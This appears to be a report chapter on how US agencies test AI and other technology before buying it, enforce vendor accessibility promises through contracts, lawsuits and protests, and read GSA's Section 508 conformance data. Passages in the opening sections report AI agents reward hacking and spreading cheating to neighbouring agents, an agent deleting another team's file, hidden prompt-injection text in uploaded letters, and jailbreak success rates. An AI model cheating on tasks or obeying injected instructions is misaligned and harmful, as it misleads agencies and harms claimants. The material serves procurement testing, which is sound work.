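The right limit depends on how much the agency will use the feature. With 200,000 files a year, a failure rate of 1 percent would put an invented diagnosis in 2,000 summaries, while a rate of 0.1 percent would put one in 200. But the stricter test requires 3,000 trials. If a reviewer takes 20 minutes to compare each summary with its file, that is 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work.

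### What the arithmetic assumes

These numbers hold only if the agency draws its trials at random from the files that staff will use. A test on 299 neatly typed files would give little evidence of how the model handles handwritten ones. The model, its settings and its instructions must also stay the same between the test and actual use.

The 1 percent limit also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 80 percent of invented diagnoses, finding none in 299 summaries supports a limit of about 1.25 percent.

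Test trials can easily fail to be independent. Ten summaries of each of 30 files would make 300 trials, but a model that handles one file badly may well fail on all ten attempts, so the agency would learn less than it would from 300 independent trials. The problem is worse for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) when they can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A buyer who tested the agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they would cheat when working together.

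Hostile users break the assumptions altogether because they look for inputs that make the system fail. Suppose a claimant discovers that hiding a certain sentence in an uploaded letter makes the feature leave out unfavourable evidence. The sentence might never appear in 3,000 ordinary files, so the system would pass its test. Once the claimant shares the sentence online, others could use it too, and the system could fail on nearly every file containing it.

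Persistence helps attackers as well. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists a 1.4 percent chance that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they may do better.

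People who try to break AI models' safeguards differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan reports that 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in its public attack contests broke a model's safeguards, and that they did so 157,308 times, an average of 133 each. A test with ordinary staff would probably have missed most of what they found. An agency should therefore report both an AI product's failure rate in ordinary use and what skilled attackers achieved with a stated amount of time and number of attempts.

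### Who tests models for the US government

The main federal body for testing advanced models is a small centre in the Commerce Department. In early 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. News reports now call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026) reports that the centre extended its testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May.

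The centre's clearest link to purchasing is an agreement with GSA, announced in March 2026, to support USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* calls USAi a "centralized procurement toolbox". The centre will choose and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and do hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. The platform's tools include document summarisation, so the benefits agency could learn something useful there before writing a solicitation.

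GSA says the agreement is meant to develop clearer, more consistent ways to measure AI systems before agencies use them. That should help officials who can't design a test themselves. The agreement supplies tools and guidance but doesn't set a minimum score for products that agencies buy. The agency would also have to test the vendor's finished feature on its own claims, using the access its contract provides.

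Other federal projects cover more specialised subjects. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it made through a partnership with the centre to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The NIST program that Kelley described, which grades models on exclusive data, will start with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, 2026). Keeping the data private is sensible, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. The benefits agency would not learn from either project how well a model summarises medical evidence.

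Buyers may not see all of the government's results. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a recent request for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Contracting officers can't cite an unpublished framework in a solicitation, and vendors can't prepare for it.

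### How far products can differ

Public results from outside government show why testing is worthwhile. Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with a benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a good score. The company ran 20 models as agents on 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

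| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. An agency that chose among these models by price alone could end up with one that cheated in most runs. It could not rely on the developer's name either, because the rates for three Google models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Gray Swan's reports on the two Gemini 4 models in the table are dated six days apart, so a vendor that switched between them could more than double the measured rate, or cut it by more than half, within a week.

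Smaller differences between models are weaker evidence, because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times and, as Faisal notes, the confidence intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, the interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An agency could reasonably use the results to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash for unsupervised work, but not to choose a model that scored 3 percent over one that scored 4.1 percent.

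A low score also reflects only one kind of behaviour. The models rank differently on resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant. For a system that reads documents uploaded by claimants, this resistance may matter more than the rate of cheating on ordinary tasks.

Gray Swan's benchmark also can't certify the product an agency buys. A vendor adds its own instructions, tools and permissions to the model, and any of these could change how often the model cheats. The 25 scenarios don't include the agency's claims work, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the agency can't check how closely they resemble that work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The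 tracker is most useful for drawing up a shortlist. The agency then still needs to test each finished product on its own tasks.

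## Making vendors answer for false or broken promises

Suppose the benefits agency tests its new case-management system at delivery and finds that claimants can't reach the upload button with a keyboard, although the vendor's ACR claimed full keyboard access. The agency now has evidence of a defect, but whether it can make the vendor do anything about it depends on the contract, how much of the price it has already paid, and whether its officials are willing to pursue the matter.

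### From refusing delivery to ending the contract

The simplest remedy, which GSA recommends, is to refuse delivery, because the agency hasn't yet paid and the vendor still has to finish the work. But refusal also hurts the agency if staff are waiting for the new system and the old one is about to be shut down.

An agency that has already accepted the system can still demand a repair. This is easier if the contract includes the "right-to-repair" terms that GSA recommends, which require the vendor to pay. GSA also wants the contract to define the testing method, which is sensible because a vendor facing a repair bill will probably first dispute the test.

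Withholding payment gives the vendor a reason to hurry. The agency can make part of the price depend on passing an accessibility test, or the contract can set a fixed deduction, called liquidated damages, for each day the product falls short.

The agency can also record the failure in its evaluation of the vendor's performance, and GSA recommends that agencies consider accessibility in those evaluations and in future awards. A bad evaluation could cost a vendor with many federal customers more than fixing the failure would, but only if officials at other agencies read it and consider it when awarding contracts.

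As a last resort, the agency can end the contract. But switching systems is expensive, and the agency might also have to pay to defend the decision in court, so a threat to terminate over one faulty upload button would not be very credible.

Many agencies don't prepare to use these remedies. In the assessment for fiscal year 2025, 38 percent told GSA they almost always include compliance or performance clauses that hold vendors accountable, and 28 percent said they rarely or never do. When they find a defect, 45 percent almost always raise it with the vendor, but about 40 percent do so half the time or less. So at least a few agencies regularly complain to vendors without regularly including accountability clauses. If a contract without these clauses still requires conformance, the agency can argue that the vendor broke it, but may have no agreed deadline or deduction to rely on.

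The 45 percent figure also covers only defects that agencies discover, and fewer than a third of agencies almost always check what vendors deliver. Agencies told GSA that leadership support for enforcement is uneven. GSA has asked Congress to explore legislation that would strengthen enforcement. It also suggested borrowing from cybersecurity, where agencies authorise a system before it operates and then monitor it.

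### Complaints and lawsuits reach the agency, not the vendor

A claimant who can't upload her medical records has no contract with the vendor. Under Section 508 she can complain to the agency and later sue it.

Few people file Section 508 complaints. Fifteen agencies told GSA they had received a total of 136 in the previous year, 81 of them at a single agency. The agencies had "fully resolved, addressed, or adjudicated" 125, which could include dismissals as well as repairs. Nine agencies have no process for tracking complaints, and three do no complaint work at all. Federal websites receive more than two billion visits a month, so the low total probably reflects how seldom people use the complaint procedure more than how well the technology works.

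Weber, a disability-rights lawyer, writes in *Orozco v. Garland Establishes a New Pathway for Challenging Inaccessible Technology* that internal complaints can take years and often achieve nothing. He gives the example of Jahinnslerth Orozco, a blind intelligence analyst at the FBI, who complained in April 2019 that much of the software analysts use every day didn't work with his screen reader. The FBI treated this as an employment discrimination complaint, dismissed it, and told him to contact the office of its Chief Information Officer, to which he had already written twice.

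Orozco sued in November 2019, and the government argued that Section 508's cross-references to other provisions gave him no right to do so. Section 508 gives people who file complaints the "remedies, procedures, and rights" in another part of the Rehabilitation Act, which takes them from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. That part allows suits only over the conduct of those who receive or provide federal assistance, and the FBI does neither when it buys software for its staff. The trial court applied the same limit to Section 508 and dismissed the case.

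The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision on 17 February 2023. In *Orozco v. Garland*, Judge Millett (2023) held that Section 508 incorporates the remedies but not the limit on who may use them. Its own rule makes them available to any individual with a disability who has filed a complaint about inaccessible technology. The government's lawyer had conceded that under its reading no group of people had a "clear" right to sue, and Millett thought Congress could hardly have authorised civil actions that nobody could bring. Successful plaintiffs can obtain a declaration or an order to the agency, but the ruling doesn't extend to claims for money.

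Public Justice's *Orozco v. Garland* describes the decision as the first appeals court opinion on the question and says every district court to decide it had ruled the other way. Public Justice is an interested party, because its lawyer argued Orozco's appeal, but the decision did make Section 508 easier to enforce. In July 2025 a judge allowed a blind social worker to sue the Department of Veterans Affairs over a new health record system that didn't work with her screen reader, according to Bloomberg Law's *VA Must Face Blind Employee's Suit Over Computer System Change* (2025). The department had unsuccessfully argued that a defence law required the change.

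Orozco's case has gone less well since then. According to *Orozco v. Bondi*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claims about four systems in March 2025, including the FBI's main case-management software, because they were exempt "national security systems". Settlement talks then failed. In 2026 the court refused to let him add a claim about iDATA, a set of codes that employees use to tag their work, deferring to an FBI official who had classified it as a national security system. Orozco argued that the FBI could fix iDATA without affecting national security, but the court said the exemption doesn't depend on that. The court also rejected his request for damages but let him add detail about an administrative system and some mobile applications, so part of the case survives more than six years after he first complained.

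If Orozco wins, the court's order will bind the FBI, but whether a vendor has to pay for the repairs will depend on its contract. If the contract never mentioned accessibility, the vendor might even earn money from the extra work.

### Protests by losing bidders

A competitor has a more direct interest in exposing a vendor's shortcomings. Losing bidders can challenge an award by filing a protest with GAO, and at least one has succeeded partly because of Section 508.

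The Social Security Administration wanted 1,470 portable systems to record hearings on disability benefits. Its solicitation made Section 508 part of the test for an acceptable product and asked each vendor for a VPAT. The agency chose York Telecom, which had quoted the highest price, after finding every other bidder technically unacceptable. York had admitted in its VPAT that its software didn't conform and wouldn't by the time of the award. CourtSmart, a losing bidder with a much lower price, had reported that its product conformed, but the agency never tested that claim.

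The agency defended its choice of York by arguing that no conforming product met its other needs, which is the reasoning behind the "best meets" exception. GAO rejected this argument in *CourtSmart Digital Systems, Inc* (2004) because the solicitation didn't allow the agency to waive the Section 508 requirement and the agency had unreasonably evaluated CourtSmart's product and experience. Accessibility was only one of several grounds for the decision, since York had also offered an audio mixer that was not on a valid government-wide contract. GAO recommended that the agency cancel York's order and either amend the solicitation or start again.

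York lost the order after disclosing defects in its software. If it had written "Supports" in every row, the agency would have had to finish its testing to find them, and CourtSmart would have had much less evidence to show GAO. Protests are therefore better at stopping an agency from ignoring a defect the vendor has admitted than at exposing one it has concealed.

Protests also depend on what the agency asked for. In a later case, GAO denied a protest against an Internal Revenue Service purchase in which the winner had offered no Braille study function, because the solicitation hadn't required one. For the same reason, a company that lost an AI contract would struggle to protest that the winner's model was biased if the solicitation set no limit on bias.

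### The California campsite case

The fullest attempt to make a vendor pay for a false accessibility promise was in California, where state law requires state bodies to follow the Section 508 standards. In January 2015 the state parks department asked for bids to build and run ReserveCalifornia.com, the main way to book a campsite in a state park. A Xerox subsidiary, which later became part of Conduent, won the contract in March 2016. The parties estimated the contract's value at more than $66 million.

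Bryan Bashin, a blind camper, sued Conduent in 2018. *Second Amended Complaint for Violations of CFCA and Unruh Civil Rights Act*, by his lawyers Elder and Levine, describes a contract whose written terms were unusually strict. The contract made accessibility mandatory and barred the department from accepting the site until testing showed that it conformed. If the site didn't meet the mandatory requirements on its launch date, the department could charge up to $10,000 a day.

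The bidder wrote that accessibility guidelines were "embedded in our design team culture" and that each new feature went through internal and third-party testing. It also submitted clean results from two automated scanners as evidence that its work conformed. In March 2017 the department asked why the formal tests before launch included no accessibility scan. The project manager replied that the company would run the automated tests again once the site's features were final, and the department accepted this.

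The website opened on 1 August 2017. According to the complaint, many pages had no titles or headings, controls and images had missing or wrong labels, and some steps required users to pass a purely visual challenge. The most popular campsites become available at 8 a.m. six months ahead and often fill quickly. Bashin could book only when a sighted friend was free to help, usually on a weekday evening, and often missed the campsites he wanted.

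Under California's False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the state's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what the state recovers. Elder and Levine argued that each time Conduent requested payment, it certified, explicitly or implicitly, that it had met the contract's requirements, including accessibility. They counted at least 16 such requests between the launch and December 2018, and at least $10 million in payments. They asked for three times the state's losses plus $11,000 for each false claim. Bashin also sued on his own behalf under the Unruh Act, a state civil rights law.

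According to the complaint, the department accepted the site when it could have rejected it. By July 2019 it had also collected no daily damages, which could have reached about $7 million by then. Elder and Levine say this happened because the department lacked the expertise to judge the vendor's testing and relied on the vendor's assurances. The department had enough power under the contract but no one to test the site with a screen reader.

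In November 2019 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Perkins Coie's *Web Accessibility Suit Alleging False Claims Act Violations Survives in California Court* (2019) explains that Bashin had alleged enough to support two theories: that Conduent never intended to do the necessary design and testing, and that it falsely certified compliance when it asked for payment. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would make a valid case if they were true.

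The parties settled in October 2023, before trial, and the court approved the agreement on 8 November. Relman Colfax (2023), a law firm that represented Bashin, valued the settlement at more than $2 million and called it one of the largest in American web accessibility litigation. The *Settlement Agreement and Release of Claims* divides the money as follows.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| State's share of the false-claims settlement | $162,500 |
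| Bashin's share of the false-claims settlement | $87,500 |
| Bashin's civil rights claims, and lawyers' fees for the whole case | $1,750,000 |
| Independent accessibility audit of the site | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,050,000** |

Only $250,000, or about 12 percent, went to settle the claim that the vendor had defrauded the state. The state kept $162,500, less than 2 percent of the $10 million it had allegedly paid in about a year. Conduent's subcontractor, US eDirect, agreed to address the audit's findings at the department's direction and "within a commercially reasonable timeframe". The agreement sets no date, but it preserves the department's rights under the contract.

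The companies denied breaking any law, and no court decided whether the site violated the contract, whether anyone knew it did, or whether the state would have withheld payment. The settlement doesn't bind other courts, but the case shows that a false-claims suit over accessibility can survive a motion to dismiss and can be expensive to defend.

State officials had seen Bashin's evidence and declined to bring the case, so it went ahead only because a disabled customer and his lawyers were willing to pursue it for five years. Relman Colfax calls the 2019 ruling one of the few in the country on such claims. In LFLegal's *Great outcome in California Whistleblower's Inaccessible Website Fraud Lawsuit* (2019), updated after the settlement, an accessibility lawyer describes the case as the first of its kind as far as she knows. Neither firm mentions a federal judgment or settlement over a false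 ACR, but there may have been one, since false-claims suits begin under seal and some end with little publicity.

### Knowledge and materiality

A broken promise is not automatically a false claim. If Conduent had tested its site properly and missed some defects, the state could have demanded repairs but would have had no fraud case. The plaintiff must also show that the vendor acted knowingly and that the falsehood was material.

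Under the California law, a vendor acts "knowingly" if it knows its statement is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The federal False Claims Act defines the term in much the same way. The second and third conditions matter most for accessibility. A vendor that entered "Supports" on a VPAT without testing could say it knew of no defects, but a court might still find that claiming conformance without testing was reckless.

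A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the government's decision to pay, or could influence it. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court made this a demanding test. It held that labeling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material, and that the government's payment in full despite knowing of a violation is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

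This means an agency can weaken its own fraud claim by continuing to pay after it finds a defect. If the benefits agency finds the defective upload button, tells nobody, pays every invoice for two years and then alleges fraud, the vendor will point to those payments. An agency that buys a nonconforming product under the "best meets" exception would have the same difficulty, because the vendor hasn't deceived it about defects the agency listed in its own determination. An agency that wants to keep a fraud claim available should object in writing when it finds a defect and withhold whatever payment the contract allows.

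The ACR must also be connected to the payment. In California the company's bid became part of the contract, which helped Bashin's lawyers link its early assurances to its later invoices. An ACR that an official downloads during market research and never mentions again would be a much weaker basis for a claim.

### Why OMB wants its AI requirements labelled material

In M-26-04, the December 2025 memorandum on LLMs, Vought says agencies should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". The stated reason is to support termination for default, which means ending a contract because of the vendor's own failure, when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label helps the agency show that the violated requirement was important. A vendor that corrects the problem when asked would not face termination under this provision.

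The memorandum doesn't mention the False Claims Act, but its wording closely resembles the Act's test, and a plaintiff would certainly quote it. After *Escobar*, that wording would be useful evidence but wouldn't settle the matter. A court would also ask whether the agency had ever withheld money from an LLM vendor for violating the principles.

The label seems to apply mainly to the vendor's disclosures, because the provision refers back to the parts of the memorandum that list them. This may make the provision easier to enforce. A plaintiff could far more easily prove that a vendor invented a benchmark score or concealed a change to the model than prove that the model lacks objectivity.

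### Could a vague AI promise be false?

The four invented promises below could all appear in an AI vendor's bid. The first two paraphrase OMB's principles.

| Promise | What could prove it false | What could prove the vendor knew |
|---|---|---|
| The model is truthful and objective | Very little, since every model makes some errors and nobody has agreed how many are too many | Messages in which staff call it unreliable or slanted |
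| Our developers built in no partisan judgments | Training instructions or system prompts that do so | The same documents, and who approved them |
| We test every release on 500 pairs of political prompts | A release with no test records | An employee who signed the statement without seeing any results |
| At most 2% of summaries contain an unsupported statement | A fair test that finds 60 such summaries in 1,000 | The vendor's own earlier test, with a similar result |

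The first promise gives a plaintiff almost no basis for a claim. If the summarising feature invents a diagnosis, the vendor can reply that it promised a truthful model, not a perfect one. The vague wording protects a vendor less if it privately believed it was breaking the promise, because the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed. But the plaintiff would still have to prove the statement was false.

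Testing a model can't reveal what its developers intended, so an acceptance test is a poor way to enforce promises about intentions, such as the one about partisan judgments. A fraud case is somewhat better, because the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

Promises about the vendor's own conduct are probably the easiest to disprove, because the vendor either ran the tests or it didn't. Much of Bashin's case rested on statements of this kind. But they are weak evidence of quality, since a vendor could run all 500 pairs, get terrible results and still have told the truth. The benefits agency should ask for the last two promises together, one about what the vendor tested and the other about what the product will achieve.

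### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose, in an invented example, that a vendor knows its product has accessibility failures that would cost $500,000 to repair. It estimates a 30 percent chance that the agency will detect them, and a 50 percent chance that the agency will act on what it finds. The chance of any consequence is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Repair is the cheaper choice only if

0.15 × penalty > $500,000,

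so the penalty must exceed about $3.3 million. "Penalty" here means everything the vendor would lose, including damages, legal costs and future sales.

If the only consequence of being caught is having to make the $500,000 repair, the vendor's expected cost of waiting is $75,000. A vendor that cares only about money would therefore deliver the defective product and hope nobody tests it. The repair clause protects the agency's budget, but to give the vendor a reason to fix the defect before delivery, the agency must also be able to deduct from its payment or decline to renew the contract.

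Ordinary penalties do not easily add up to $3.3 million. Deductions of $10,000 a day, the maximum in the California contract, would take 334 days to reach that amount. If a court set the government's loss at the $500,000 repair cost, triple damages plus $11,000 for each of 16 invoices would total about $1.7 million, roughly half of what is needed. A court might calculate the loss differently, but the chance that a defect leads to a successful fraud case is surely far below 50 percent.

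Raising the odds of a penalty works better. If the agency tests every delivery, detects 90 percent of such failures and acts on 90 percent of those, the necessary penalty falls to about $617,000. The agency could reach that amount in 62 days at California's daily rate, without proving what anyone at the vendor knew.

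## Judging whether federal technology became accessible

Agencies have had to buy accessible technology since 2001, but by their own account most of their busiest web pages, documents and videos still don't fully conform. GSA reports that conformance scores for fiscal year 2025 averaged 1.96 out of 5 and ranged from 0 to 4.94. Thirty-five of the 60 agencies scored 2 or lower, and eight scored above 4. The top and bottom groups both include agencies with fewer than 100 employees and agencies with at least 75,000, so size was not the deciding factor.

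FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds* reported that the Social Security Administration was the only major agency GSA rated "Very High" in every category. Veterans Affairs, Housing and Urban Development, Labor and Justice rated "Low" or "Very Low" in every category. The Justice Department is also responsible for reporting on how well other agencies comply.

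GSA asks agencies to test their ten most-viewed public web pages, internal pages and public documents, and their five most-viewed videos. The table gives the share that fully conformed. The earlier figures come from GSA's *Governmentwide Findings* for 2024.

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 22% | 23% | 37% |
| Internal web pages | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| Public documents | 24% | 25% | 37% |
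| Videos | 29% | 34% | 45% |
| Average conformance score, out of 5 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 1.96 |
| Respondents | 249 | 245 | 60 |

The most common defects are basic. On web pages, the same five defects were the most common in all three years, including missing text alternatives and low contrast. Documents also tend to have the wrong reading order or lack proper titles and headings. In videos, the main defect in 2025 concerned the controls for audio description, a narration of what is happening on screen. GSA thinks better authoring could prevent many of these defects. An employee can add a heading to a document or a description to a picture without new software.

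### What a score of 1.96 means

The average score doesn't mean that 39 percent of federal technology conforms. It combines nine measures for each agency, or 540 in all. Where an agency has no test results to report, GSA enters a zero, and its counts imply about 199 of these zeros. Even if everything that agencies tested had conformed perfectly, the average would have been only

5 × (540 − 199) / 540 = 3.16.

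Missing results therefore account for about 60 percent of the gap between 1.96 and a perfect 5.

"Fully conformant" is also a strict standard, because a single failure fails the whole item. If a page has an independent 98 percent chance of passing each of the 38 WCAG criteria, its chance of passing all of them is 0.98^38, or about 46 percent. The standards require full conformance, but the percentages don't distinguish a page with one badly worded link from a page that a blind person can't use at all.

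GSA's 2024 survey let respondents give more detailed answers about ten common products. Only 7 percent of respondents said their employee performance portal fully conformed, but 31 percent rated it at least 90 percent conformant. For chat systems, the figures were 33 and 61 percent. These are respondents' own estimates, and more than half didn't know how well the performance portal conformed or said the question didn't apply.

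Strictness can't explain all of the failures, though. In 2024 respondents reported an average of 7.5 defects per public page tested and rated 62 percent of tested pages as fully conformant. If both figures describe the same pages, the failing pages averaged about 20 defects. GSA left out one respondent that reported an average of 25,950 defects per page.

Agencies can also choose which pages they test routinely, which probably raises the reported rates. In 2025, 72 percent of the public pages that agencies tested routinely fully conformed, compared with 37 percent of their most-viewed public pages. The most-viewed pages may be more complicated, but the testing methods probably also contributed to the gap. In 2024, respondents mostly tested public pages with automated scans alone, which GSA warned could inflate reported conformance. For the most-viewed pages, agencies had to report failures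 for each standard.

The 43 agencies that didn't respond in 2025 add more uncertainty. They include the Small Business Administration and the committee that arranges federal purchases from people who are blind or severely disabled. The average for all 103 agencies would be 1.14 if those 43 had all scored 0 and 3.23 if they had all scored 5, though neither extreme is likely. The average also appears to give every agency equal weight, so a commission with a few dozen employees counts as much as Veterans Affairs.

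### Why better purchasing did not go with better results

For anyone who hopes to improve AI through government purchasing, GSA's most important finding is that agencies with higher purchasing scores did not have meaningfully higher conformance. Purchasing was the agencies' strongest area, averaging 3.44 out of 5. Testing and repair was the weakest, at 2.00, but scores in that area did correlate moderately with conformance. Purchasing scores did not correlate meaningfully with testing scores either.

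GSA blames weak follow-through, since agencies write requirements into contracts more often than they check what vendors deliver. That explanation is plausible, but the purchasing score is a poor test of it because the score averages six steps. An agency that almost always considers accessibility in market research, solicitations and evaluations, but never includes accountability clauses, pursues defects or checks deliveries, would score 2.5. So would an agency that does all six things "sometimes". If accessibility depends mainly on checking deliveries, one agency's technology could be much more accessible than the other's. GSA publishes each agency's responses, so a researcher could compare conformance with the answers on checking alone.

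A second explanation is that most of the conformance score covers things agencies didn't buy. Seven of its nine measures cover web pages, documents and videos, many of which agency staff make themselves, and only two cover hardware and software. Even an excellent accessibility requirement in a contract has no effect on an employee who posts a badly structured PDF. Contractors build some federal websites, so purchasing should have some effect on those measures, but it could easily be small.

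Even for software and hardware, any effect would be hard to detect, because agencies tested 5 percent or less of what they own. The tested items may also be years old. An agency that improved its solicitations in 2024 would still be using systems it bought under the old ones.

Errors in the agencies' answers could hide a real relationship as well. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose that the true correlation between purchasing practice and conformance is 0.5, and that random error makes up half of the variation in each score. The correlation in the data would then be about

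0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25.

With 60 agencies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.25 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so GSA could have missed a fairly substantial relationship.

The same errors affect the testing scores, but those scores did correlate with conformance, partly because missing results count as zeros. An agency that tracks no test results can't score above 2.2, however good its technology is.

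For these reasons, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence that purchasing rules can't work. But it counts against the hope that agencies with good purchasing procedures would have visibly more accessible technology than the rest.

GSA's combined measure of policy, purchasing and testing gives a somewhat more encouraging result. Of the 36 agencies that scored above 2.5 on these practices, 16 also scored above 2.5 on conformance, compared with only three of the other 24. Good practices seem to help, though more than half of the agencies that reported them still scored poorly on conformance.

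Earlier attempts to find out which practices matter were inconclusive. GSA's *Appendix B* to the 2024 assessment describes 22 regressions, statistical models that estimate how well one factor predicts another. None was statistically significant and also explained more than 75 percent of the variation in outcomes. That threshold is very high for survey data, so the results don't show that the practices had no effect.

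### Why the three years are not a trend

GSA changed what it measured between 2024 and 2025, so the modest rise from 1.74 to 1.96 may not reflect progress. Bureaus inside large departments could submit their own conformance data in 2024, but only their parent agencies did so in 2025. GSA also dropped the questions about ten common products, which had made up a quarter of the 2024 score, and added general measures of hardware and software. Without those questions, 67 more respondents would have been in the lowest group in 2024.

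The results for the most-viewed items aren't comparable between 2024 and 2025 either. GSA attributes part of the increase to fewer agencies saying they lacked the resources to test, which produced fewer zeros. This implies that it counted untested items as failures. In 2025, 48 of 60 agencies submitted results for public web pages, so 37 percent across all agencies would be about 46 percent among those that tested. In 2024, only about half of respondents submitted results, and by a similar calculation, 23 percent would be about 45 percent. On this rough estimate, the rate for public web pages barely changed, while the rate for documents fell from about 57 to 49 percent.

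The comparison between 2023 and 2024 is better, although GSA asked about a different set of ten products each year. Of the 230 respondents that took part in both years, 115 had a higher conformance score in 2024, 114 had a lower one and one had the same score. GSA reported that the average score for "maturity", its term for how well developed an accessibility program is, rose from 2.17 to 2.37 over the same period. Sixty-one respondents improved their programs but reported lower conformance.

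### Evidence from outside the agencies

Because the agencies assess themselves, the results include their mistakes. In the 2023 assessment, GSA found that some respondents had probably taken "partially supports" in a vendor's report to mean that the product conformed. Others entered placeholder answers so that the online form would let them continue.

GAO's *Federal Accessibility* (2024) considered the information in that assessment "sufficiently reliable" for its purposes, based on interviews with GSA officials, a review of GSA's working papers and a comparison of the published figures with the underlying responses. Those checks can show whether GSA added up the answers correctly, but not whether the answers were true.

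Outsiders also had to point out the long gap in the Justice Department's reporting. *DOJ Finally Releasing a Report on Federal Website Accessibility* (2023), by the think tank ITIF, recounts that ITIF did so in June 2021 and also found many federal websites inaccessible. Seven senators from both parties then wrote to ask the department why it had stopped reporting, according to GPB's *DOJ fails to report on making federal websites accessible to disabled people*. GPB also reported that nearly a third of the most popular federal websites were difficult for disabled people to use.

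Justice Department data released in February 2023 showed that one in ten public websites at major agencies, and three in five internal ones, were not fully accessible, according to Senator Bob Casey's summary in JD Supra's *Long Overdue Report Shows Deficient Accessibility for Many Federal Websites*. Casey called the release an "abridged data set" and asked for something closer to the fuller 2012 report (MyChesCo's *Casey Reacts to New Data from DOJ*). The data also showed that the limited maturity of agencies' Section 508 programs was "largely unchanged" after ten years, according to Federal News Network's *After 10 years, limited maturity of agencies’ Section 508 programs ‘largely unchanged’*.

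That December, GSA reported that less than 30 percent of agencies' most-viewed pages, documents and videos fully conformed. Within a year, the government had published figures suggesting that 90 percent of its public websites were accessible but that most of its most-viewed content was not. The reports measured different things, and both relied on agencies' self-assessments. The Environmental Protection Agency told reporters that month that 93 percent of its websites conformed, according to FedScoop's *Government not meeting minimum accessibility standards on federal websites, GSA report finds*. GSA's automated scans, which don't depend on agencies' answers, had found at least one accessibility problem on many federal sites.

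The Justice Department no longer provides separate evidence. Its *Appendix D* (2024) adopts GSA's assessment as the department's own report to Congress and the President. This spares agencies a second survey, but any error in GSA's data now affects both reports. Congressional attention may have weakened too. Government Executive's *Agencies still struggle with online accessibility, GSA says* notes that Casey, who had pressed the issue as chairman of the Senate's aging committee, lost his seat in 2024.

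The newest audit is GAO's *Federal Accessibility*, published on 19 November 2026. GAO concludes that agencies are "not consistently meeting" the technology needs of people with disabilities, which broadly agrees with GSA's data.

GSA has asked Congress to use reports by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, and to direct agencies to get independent checks of their most-used public services. There still appears to be no government-wide conformance rate based on outside testers manually checking a representative sample of federal technology.

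### What would have happened without the law

Low conformance doesn't show that Section 508 had little effect, because conformance might have been even lower without it. If 37 percent of the busiest public pages conform now, the law has achieved a lot if only 10 percent would have conformed without it, but very little if 35 percent would have. Nobody has measured what the rate would have been without the law, and it would be hard to estimate now. The purchasing duty took effect for all agencies at the same time, which left no similar group to compare them with. GSA's first comprehensive assessment came 22 years later, so there is no comparable baseline either.

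Differences among agencies are at best weak evidence of Section 508's effect. Eve Hill, a disability rights lawyer, told FedScoop that the Social Security Administration's results show that agencies benefit from adopting and following accessibility policies. But Social Security serves many older and disabled people, and might have invested in accessibility without a legal requirement.

The first GSA assessment offers a limited test of whether public scrutiny helps. GSA published it in December 2023, the same month that OMB issued new accessibility guidance, and some respondents said they had used the two documents to guide improvements. In the next assessment, their programs were more developed on average, but their technology was no more accessible. But that assessment covered activities only up to May 2024, so agencies had about five months to respond. Writing a policy or appointing a program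 manager takes much less time than repairing or replacing a case-management system.

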